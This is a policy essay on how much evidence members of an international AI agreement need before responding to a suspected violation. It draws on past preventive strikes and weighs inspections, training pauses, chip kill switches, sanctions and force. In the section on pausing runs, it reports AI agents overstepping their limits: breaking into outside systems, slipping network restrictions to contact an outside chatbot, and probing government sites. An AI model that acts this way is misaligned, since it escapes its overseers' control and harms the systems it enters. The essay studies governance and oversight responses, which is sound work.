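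Members could enforce an agreement quickly and more safely by building enforcement into chips they have agreed to put under joint control. With permission codes like those in Plan A, a joint body could stop a suspected training run by withholding the next code. This would probably not count as a use of force, since the owners would have agreed to it in advance and nobody would have to cross a border. The members could then set the standard of proof themselves. However, the method would not work on chips that a violator had kept out of the system.

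## What preventive strikes on incomplete evidence achieved

Governments have several times attacked suspected weapons programmes without proof of a violation. At other times they have held back despite strong evidence, or missed a large programme. In most of these cases, officials had to decide how long they could safely keep checking.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. It had some grounds, since in 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, had publicly called the reactor purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

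It was much less clear how soon the reactor could have supplied a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of the reactor's yearly plutonium output. These imply very different breakout times to a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
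| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |

Even by Israel's estimate, Iraq would have needed a year of production to get the plutonium. Israel's leaders faced a much earlier deadline because they expected the reactor to start in July or September, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin also faced an election on 30 June and feared that his opponents would not act. The response window for an air strike was therefore about to close at least a year before Iraq could have had the plutonium.

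According to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israel had already tried diplomatic pressure, and its agents had blown up reactor parts in France in 1979. But inspection was still an option. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and the IAEA would have visited every two to four weeks. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If the technicians or inspectors had detected this, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

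Critics of the inspections pointed out that Iraq had shut IAEA inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Waiting looks fairly safe in hindsight, because a fuel cutoff would have stopped production and been easy to reverse if the suspicion was wrong.

Twelve days after the attack, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, with the United States voting in favour. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards system and noted that Iraq had accepted inspections, which the agency said had worked satisfactorily. It considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no penalty on Israel.

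*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was a slower route. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Outsiders saw very little of this new programme, whereas French technicians would have reported on Osirak every day.

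Historians still disagree about what Iraq intended before the attack. Reiter, citing a memoir by the physicist Khidhir Hamza, writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. A former co-author later accused Hamza of exaggerating. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the programme was drifting and that political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best". A policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor without inspections. That aim would still have been a reason for concern, but if Iraqi sources have not settled what Iraq intended, Israel could hardly have been sure in 1981.

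Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. In what Reiter considers the best version of this argument, Jeremy Tamsett attributes this to the loss of the reactor, which left Iraq with the harder task of enriching uranium. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate, and that Iraq still had not solved the problems of weapon design by 1991. The attack may well have delayed a plutonium bomb, if Iraq was going to make one. But Iraq's larger, secret programme ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israel could not have counted on.

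### What inspectors found in Iraq in 1991

When a US-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, its target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later uncovered more than 20, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air.

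Iraq had also started a crash programme in August 1990 to make one bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. It admitted this only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb vary. In 1990 the head of its programme expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and Iraq to then have enough uranium for one bomb. Albright estimated that it could have had enough for two by 1995. Iraqi scientists still had to develop the explosive lenses and make the weapon small enough for a missile.

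The bombing did not end Iraq's programme, because pilots could hit only the sites they knew about. Inspectors found the rest of the programme and supervised its destruction. They had far stronger powers than usual, which Iraq had accepted as a condition of the ceasefire.

Iraq had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years without an effective response. The IAEA concluded that it had to look beyond declared sites, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Dick Cheney, who had been defense secretary during the Gulf War, concluded that reassuring estimates could be badly wrong, and as vice-president he used this to argue for acting against Iraq again. In a speech in August 2002, he recalled that analysts had told him Saddam was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb, when Saddam might have been within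 a year of one.

### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had already made. The rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and North Korea could have extracted it within months. The Pentagon planned a strike. Defense Secretary William Perry and his assistant secretary Ashton Carter later wrote in the *Washington Post* that they had been highly confident of destroying the site without releasing radiation.

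The evidence was strong, since North Korea was unloading the reactor openly, but a war would have been ruinous. Planners told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the United States repeated Osirak in Korea, the North Koreans would "be coming south". A strike on the reactor also could not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already hidden, and US intelligence agencies thought it more likely than not that the country had enough for one or two bombs.

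Even certainty about a violation does not justify a strike if stopping the violation would do more harm than the violation itself. American officials were close to that position. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, while the White House was discussing reinforcements for South Korea, and in October the United States and North Korea agreed to a deal that froze plutonium production for eight years. North Korea also worked on enrichment in secret, and the deal delayed a bomb but did not prevent one.

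### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Most also judged that it had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for centrifuges.

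The experience of 1991 influenced the document. In it, the agencies judged with high confidence that they were not detecting portions of Iraq's weapons programmes. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence could indicate good concealment, so inspectors who found nothing would have trouble reassuring anyone.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication in three months of intrusive inspections that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". His inspectors were also supervising the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks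 later.

Nothing in the intelligence estimate required such haste. If Iraq could not have had a nuclear weapon before 2007, at least 45 months remained. Even if Iraq had been equally likely to finish on any day of that period, which exaggerates the danger, a six-month check would have had only a 13 per cent chance of ending too late. If a false alarm does 50 units of harm and a missed violation does 100, as in the earlier example, immediate action is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 79 per cent. The nuclear evidence was nowhere near that strong after ElBaradei's report. The analysts thought Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons, so for those there was no breakout to prevent. Waiting a few more months would have mattered only if Iraq was about to use them or give them away.

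The invasion force had a much shorter deadline, because more than 200,000 troops were already in the region and keeping them there through the summer would have been expensive and difficult. As at Osirak, the deadline came from the attackers' own preparations and fell well before the suspected weapon could have been ready.

The inspectors' failure to find weapons should have lowered confidence that Iraq had any. Suppose that officials began 90 per cent sure and that each search of a suspected site had only a 10 per cent chance of finding real stocks. If the searches were independent, the chance that 30 of them would all miss the stocks would be 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. The probability that the stocks existed would then be

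(0.9 × 0.042) ÷ (0.9 × 0.042 + 0.1) = 28 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the searches might all have failed for the same reason, such as a leak of the inspectors' plans. But 30 empty searches were still some evidence unless the searches were worthless, in which case there was little point in sending the inspectors.

After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched for well over a year and reported in 2004 that it had found no weapons stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year, although Saddam hoped to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended. He had also wanted Iran to remain unsure what weapons he had. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

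The main charge behind the invasion was therefore false, though Iraq had broken other rules, including the limit on missile range. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the violence that followed. The case also shows how hard it can be for a government to disprove such a charge, since Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly and could not produce convincing records.

### Syria, 2007

In spring 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert. According to President Bush's memoir *Decision Points* (2010), the CIA had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because it could not find the plants needed to turn the reactor's plutonium into a weapon. Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his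 intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection, with military force in reserve.

Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor. He recalls in his memoir that when Bush asked whether anyone else in the meeting agreed, nobody raised a hand. He thought the faulty intelligence on Iraq had made his colleagues cautious.

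Israel bombed the building on 6 September. US officials think the reactor could have begun operating soon afterwards. Olmert had nearly the same evidence as Bush but more to fear from a Syrian bomb. He also expected that exposing the reactor would give Syria time to protect it. Israel said nothing publicly, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Accusing Syria publicly before the strike might have strengthened Israel's case but made war more likely.

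The IAEA later judged that the building had very likely been a reactor, and in 2025 it reported finding uranium particles at one of three other sites it had linked to the building. Nobody has found that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor. Israel appears to have been right about the building, but the weapons programme that Bush wanted confirmed is still unproven. If an agreement had banned undeclared reactors whatever their purpose, the American evidence would already have been enough to establish a violation.

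### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It did not find that Iran was building a weapon. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

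Israeli intelligence officials believed that Iran had decided to speed up both enrichment and work on a weapon, according to Just Security's *Why War?* American agencies had concluded in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* argues that Iran posed an urgent risk but not an imminent threat, since it had been on the threshold for more than a year and nobody had presented evidence that it had decided to go further.

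The disagreement was partly about which step was the deadline. Iran needed less than a week to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so evidence that it had decided to build one might have come too late to stop the enrichment. Building the weapon would have taken months more, but the Arms Control Association's analysts accept that this work would have been harder to detect and disrupt than enrichment. That is the best argument for striking while the uranium was still at known sites, but it holds only if the strikes destroy the uranium.

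Alternatives to bombing remained. Reuters reported that the IAEA had planned to inspect the newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. American and Iranian negotiators had arranged to meet in Oman two days later.

An early US defence intelligence assessment, described by Fortune (2025), found that Iran had moved some of its enriched uranium before the strikes and that its centrifuges were largely intact. The entrance at Fordow had collapsed, but the underground plant had survived. Later assessments found more damage. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* described widespread destruction of centrifuge facilities. According to The News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*, American analysts thought the attacks had lengthened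 the time Iran would need to build a weapon from between three and six months to between nine and twelve.

That extra half-year is how much longer Iran would take to build a bomb once it decided to, and it helps other governments only if they notice that Iran has started. They are now much less likely to notice. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation the following month. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

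In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran replied that they had been illegally attacked. Grossi attended US-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and a mediator said the talks had made progress, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again two days after the second meeting.

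Fortune (2026) reported that American leaders variously described the new war as necessary to set back the nuclear programme or to pre-empt a missile attack, and that Trump also said he wanted regime change. Without a single stated reason, outsiders cannot say what evidence would have been enough to justify the war. After two months of fighting, American analysts had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon. *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported an intelligence assessment that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position.

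As of June 2026, IAEA inspectors had been able to visit declared facilities only at the Bushehr nuclear power station in the latest reporting period. They had no access to ten other declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not affected. The agency could not verify how many centrifuges Iran had or whether enrichment had stopped. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Bushehr was still the only site inspected in the last quarter. The agency aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by then it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months.

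Western officials now think Iran is more likely to pursue a bomb in secret than it was before the first strikes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, so Iran may well be further from a bomb. But other governments are less likely to find out if it starts to build one.

### Whether strikes delay a programme

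Braut-Hegghammer proposed in a 2011 policy brief that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and have trouble finding another supplier. A state partway to making its own nuclear material may or may not rebuild. A state that can already make it knows how to rebuild and has a new reason to want a deterrent, so a strike might bring it closer to a bomb. The Arms Control Association gave a similar warning about Iran in 2020.

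Syria and Iraq fit this pattern, but the brief came out after both strikes, so only Iran can test it. So far there is no public evidence that Iran has rushed to build a weapon, but this is weak evidence that it has not, because inspectors are shut out of its enrichment plants.

An AI developer would probably resemble Iran more than Syria. Its researchers would still know how to train a model after losing a data centre, and the attack would give their government a reason to hide the next one.

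In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analysed a larger set of cases from 1941 to 2000 in which countries attacked nuclear programmes or considered doing so. They found that countries were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the suspected state before, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. None of these factors measures the quality of the evidence. A government may have good reason to fear an autocratic enemy more than a friendly democracy, since a missed violation would probably do more harm. But if governments mainly attack states they already fear, the record is little guide to how well they judge evidence against other states.

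*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. The effect of an attack is harder to estimate than the reasons for it are to explain, because nobody can observe how fast the programme would have advanced otherwise. There are also few peacetime cases. Excluding wartime bombing, Braut-Hegghammer counted only three targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure by 2011, and one of those was the sabotage of a Norwegian heavy-water plant during the Second World War.

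### Counting the errors

| Case | What officials believed | What is known now | Action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | The reactor would supply bombs | It was poorly suited to this, and Iraq's plans are disputed | Israel bombed it | Possible false alarm |
| Iraq, before 1991 | A bomb was five to ten years away | Iraq had a large secret programme and was closer | No effective response until the war over Kuwait | Missed violation |
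| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium for five or six bombs was within reach | This was correct | The US planned a strike, then made a deal | Known violation, postponed but not prevented |
| Iraq, 2003 | Iraq had stockpiles and active programmes | It had neither | The US and its allies invaded | False alarm on the main charge |
| Syria, 2007 | High confidence in a reactor, low confidence in a weapons programme | It was very likely a reactor | Israel bombed it after the US declined | None over the reactor, purpose unproven |
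| Iran, 2025 | The US and Israel disagreed about a decision to build a bomb | Still disputed | Israel and the US bombed nuclear sites | Undetermined |
| Iran, 2026 | Officials gave several reasons for war | Inspectors cannot check | The US and Israel attacked again | Undetermined |

Five attacks are too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Counting one clear false alarm among the five gives a rate of 20 per cent, but even if the five were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Counting Osirak as a false alarm too would double the estimate, and the two attacks on Iran could move it either way.

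The sample is also far from random, because these cases are famous for the dramatic events that occurred. More than 180 countries without nuclear weapons belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody has attacked the great majority of them over a suspected weapons programme. The share of attacks that hit an innocent country is therefore much higher than the share of innocent countries that are attacked. A government deciding whether to join an AI agreement would care most about its own risk of being attacked while complying, which cannot be calculated from a list of attacks.

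Missed violations are even harder to count because they become known only if someone exposes them. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its programme might have stayed hidden for several more years, and the table would not count it as a missed violation.

The decisions also affected one another, whereas statistical estimates of an error rate usually assume that decisions are independent. Officials who remembered missing Iraq's programme in 1991 were more willing to believe the worst in 2002, and the mistake that followed made their successors and colleagues more cautious about Syria.

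Attacks can also destroy the evidence needed to judge whether they were justified. Syria cleared the bombed site before inspectors arrived, and the IAEA has lost track of Iran's uranium. Investigators could establish that the 2003 invasion was a mistake partly because the invaders occupied Iraq and could search it for more than a year. After an air strike, the accused government still controls the site and can keep everyone out.

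## Matching the proof required to how easily a response can be undone

If inspectors question the staff of an innocent data centre, the staff lose a few hours, but an air strike on it may kill people, which nobody can undo. The threshold formula accounts for this difference through F, the harm from a false alarm. The easier a response is to undo, the smaller F is, and the less proof the parties need.

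F depends partly on how long a mistake lasts:

F = lasting harm + daily harm × days until the parties correct the mistake.

Suppose that a missed violation does 100 units of harm, and that pausing an innocent training run does 0.5 units of lasting harm plus 0.15 for each day of the pause. A 30-day pause then does 5 units of harm. With 90 days of breakout time left and a check that takes 30 days, the parties should order the pause if the probability of a violation is above 13 per cent. If the pause lasted six months instead, it would do 27.5 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to 45 per cent. The parties can therefore act on weaker evidence if they can rely on correcting a mistake quickly.

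### Seven responses, from a question to an attack

The table covers seven responses, with the same 90 days left and the same 30-day check. The costs are invented.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | What the parties can restore | What they cannot restore | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | 0.1 | Normal work | Staff time | 0.15% |
| Short-notice inspection | 1 | Normal work | Secrets the inspectors saw | 1.5% |
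| Monitored pause | 5 | The run, from a snapshot | The lost weeks | 13% |
| Suspension of chip supply | 50 | Deliveries | The buyer's trust in its supplier | 60% |
| Sanctions | 100 | Trade, slowly | Businesses that failed | 75% |
| Sabotage | 200 | Machines and files | Trust in shared monitoring | 86% |
| Force | 500 | Buildings | Lives | 94% |

Questions and inspections only gather information, so their figures come from the formula for when a check is worth doing. The other five come from the formula for acting before the check is complete.

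Governments would argue about every figure in the table, but the order would be harder to dispute, except for sabotage. Corrupting one training run might do less damage than a year of sanctions, since the developer could return to an earlier snapshot. But sabotage is secret, so an innocent victim has no chance to answer the charge, and the attacker may never learn of its mistake. A state that discovered the sabotage would probably disconnect the inspectors' sensors from its network. Sabotage can also spread, as Stuxnet did to computers far outside Iran.

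The pause matters most to the design of an agreement because, without it, a government that put the probability of a violation at, say, 40 per cent could only ask more questions and send more inspectors while the suspected run continued.

### Questions and inspections

A member needs almost no proof to request an explanation, so the main concern is how soon the answer arrives. Under the MIRI draft, a member must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarifications, and they think even five may be too many. They are probably right, since a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete 10^26 FLOP in six days. The operator of a monitored data centre already keeps the relevant records and could answer within hours.

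Existing agreements seldom state a required probability for inspections, but their voting rules have a similar effect. The table compares three of these agreements with the MIRI draft and the closely related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It.

| Agreement | Vote on an inspection | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object | 12 hours to object |
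| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Needs 30 of 51 council members | 96 hours to decide |
| 2015 Iran deal | Five of eight members could settle a dispute over access | 24 days from request to access |
| MIRI draft | Needs every council member | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |
| The book's draft treaty | Needs a majority of 15 council members | Access within 24 hours of the agency's call |

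The chemical weapons rule requires the least proof, because the accuser does not have to persuade anyone that a violation is likely. Council members may block a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of them consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 of the 41 members do not vote to block it.

The test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, reverses the default by requiring the council to approve an inspection before it begins. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days, and might see military sites that had nothing to do with nuclear tests. A mistaken inspection would therefore do more harm than one at a chemical plant, which is a good reason to require more support. The council would also have to vote again before inspectors could drill. An AI agreement could similarly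 let inspectors count chips and read power meters after the first vote, but require a second vote before they examined training code.

The Iran deal gave Iran and the IAEA 14 days to settle a dispute over access. The deal's eight members then had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three more to comply. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. A total of 24 days was tolerable when breakout took a year and uranium left traces that inspectors could still find. A million H100-equivalents could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 29 days, so the same procedure would take more than four-fifths of that time.

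The process in the MIRI draft is much faster once the council has approved an inspection. During the 24 hours before access, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The searches would stop someone from driving away with chips, but someone could still send the weights out over the internet in minutes. The agreement should therefore also let officials record or cut the site's outgoing traffic as soon as another member requests an inspection. The book's draft suggests placing every large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, so that distance does not delay the inspectors.

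The requirement for consensus is the draft's weak point. The council's first two members would be the United States and China. If they adopted the chemical weapons default instead, an inspection would go ahead unless both objected, so each could inspect the other whenever it wished. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would then be the main protection against harassment. That limit is reasonable for two governments that also have permanent monitors at declared sites, though a violator might stage suspicious events elsewhere to use up its rival's inspections.

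Governments may not request inspections even when the standard of proof is low. The United States has publicly accused several members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of violations, yet no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a request is a public accusation, and the accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Frequent random inspections would make each visit less of an accusation. An agreement could also require its technical body to inspect whenever a sensor reading passed an agreed level, so that no government had to make the request.

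### Pausing a training run

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a developer can stop training quickly and start again within weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the company's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross its threshold for critical hacking ability. The company did not wait for conclusive tests. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

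OpenAI also adopted a low standard of proof for future pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described new tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. Like the chemical weapons rule, this procedure makes action the default, which suits a response that the company can reverse the same day.

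A month later, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Drawing on the company's account, 吴 (2026) reported in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the run two and a half hours after that, well over the 30 minutes allowed by the August procedure, unless they had paused it first.

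The shutdown mechanism itself can be much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. If the system fails, the output also stops, so a saboteur could not keep a run going by disabling the system. Control Room covers inference, including the output that models produce during reinforcement learning. Pretraining does not depend on such output, so an AI agreement would need a similar switch for pretraining runs.

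On 25 September, five days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the company's paid developer services kept running. But 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the company would not restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more safeguards. OpenAI therefore lost that run even though the pause was temporary. However, it had a reason to distrust the model, whereas a developer cleared of a false alarm could continue from its last snapshot.

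Anthropic took similar steps after its models broke into outside systems. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of it by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

These companies were stopping their own work because it worried them. A government hiding a prohibited run would not press the switch, so an international body would need some control of its own. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to build this into chips. With mutual kill switches, either country could permanently shut off the other's clusters. With multilateral licences, chips would run only while several parties kept approving them. After a false alarm, licensed chips could restart at once, but chips disabled by a kill switch would be permanently lost. An agreement could therefore allow a licence to be withheld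 on a 13 per cent suspicion, but the proof required to use a kill switch should be closer to that required for an attack.

Chips can also stay in use during a monitored pause. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI progress by moving chips from research to serving customers. In its example, the share of a company's computing used to improve AI capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while customers receive 51 per cent. The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Reallocating chips in this way would greatly reduce what a pause costs an innocent company.

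However, checking how a company uses its chips is harder than checking that they are off. Dean and Larsen expect that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried to cheat. Within that margin, a company with ten million H100-equivalents could hide the use of 600,000, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in five days. Their method is therefore better suited to a gradual slowdown than to stopping one suspected run. To stop a run, inspectors would need to watch the chips directly, or limit the connections between them so that they could serve customers but not train models.

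### Chip supplies and sanctions

Chip supply is easy to suspend if the agreement already controls deliveries. Under the book's draft, members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the agency would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to non-members. To suspend a suspected violator, the agency could treat it as a non-member until the check was complete.

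Lifting the suspension would not fully undo its effects. A country that had lost its supply once would look for other suppliers or build its own factories, which would make it harder to monitor for years. An innocent country would have as much reason to do this as a guilty one. A suspension also cannot stop a run if the violator has already installed the chips, so it is most useful against a project that is still growing. Proof of 60 per cent would not be enough to justify a suspension that had no chance of working in time.

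For sanctions, the 2015 Iran deal is the most developed model. The deal suspended earlier UN sanctions and included a procedure for restoring them, called snapback. Any of its participants could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance by Iran. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. No one had to prove a violation to the Council's satisfaction. The rule slightly reduced the harm from restoring sanctions by mistake, because it largely spared contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned.

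Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, despite efforts by Russia and China to delay them. Snapback therefore overcame the veto that usually protects a state with a powerful ally. But Iran had begun exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, more than six years earlier. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members objected because the United States had already left the deal. The European governments acted only weeks before their right to use snapback would have expired.

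The procedure also made sanctions easier to impose than to lift. Lifting them again requires a new Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. One government can therefore keep sanctions in place after the suspicion has gone, which makes them hard to reverse. An AI agreement could use the same fast trigger but let sanctions lapse after 90 days unless a majority of its members voted to renew them. This would give a violator's allies some chance of ending the sanctions early, but it would also give an innocent country a way out.

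### Sabotage and force under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council act against a member once the council "determines there was a violation". The council may require more monitoring, restrict the member's AI activities, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. The same finding is enough for any of these five responses. By the reasoning behind the scale, the council should be able to order more monitoring on a modest suspicion, but should need near certainty before recommending a strike.

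The draft also lacks a general power to pause a run on suspicion. The technical body can pause an approved run, but this power does not clearly cover a run whose owner denies it exists or says it is smaller than it looks. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before attacking, but they set no deadline for the ruling. A power to order an interim pause, like a court's provisional measures, would make waiting safer.

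A member needs only "credible evidence" to take Protective Actions on its own, but it must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and equipment it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. This is useful because an accused government would know how to end the attack. But the statement need not include any evidence. Requiring evidence would make unfounded attacks harder to justify, although intelligence agencies would resist the requirement.

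Under the draft, the other members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. A later review can restore a withheld licence but not a bombed data centre, so the promise not to retaliate should depend on prior approval, at least for actions that would destroy something. The draft's exception for emergencies would be hard to remove, since a government that believed its survival was at stake would act anyway.

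### The harm that reversible measures do

The strongest objection to acting on weak evidence is that even reversible measures have costs, and the parties would use them often. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, a million H100s cost about $31 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $500 million, before counting staff or buildings. Monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered, though the company said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

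A developer that pauses can also lose its position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's August pause could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own safety report. Between countries, the loss could be larger. A country with a six-month lead would lose a sixth of it in a 30-day pause if its rival kept working, and six mistaken pauses could eliminate the lead.

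Rivals would therefore have a reason to raise false alarms. Many people already suspect such motives. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks it is fair to ask whether leading companies that call for a slowdown are also serving their competitive interests, though she found the safety concerns harder to dismiss after the events of the summer. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, President Trump told reporters after OpenAI's second pause that "they want to stop our progress" because the United States was leading China. A president who suspects this of domestic critics would suspect the same motive behind a Chinese request to halt an American training run.

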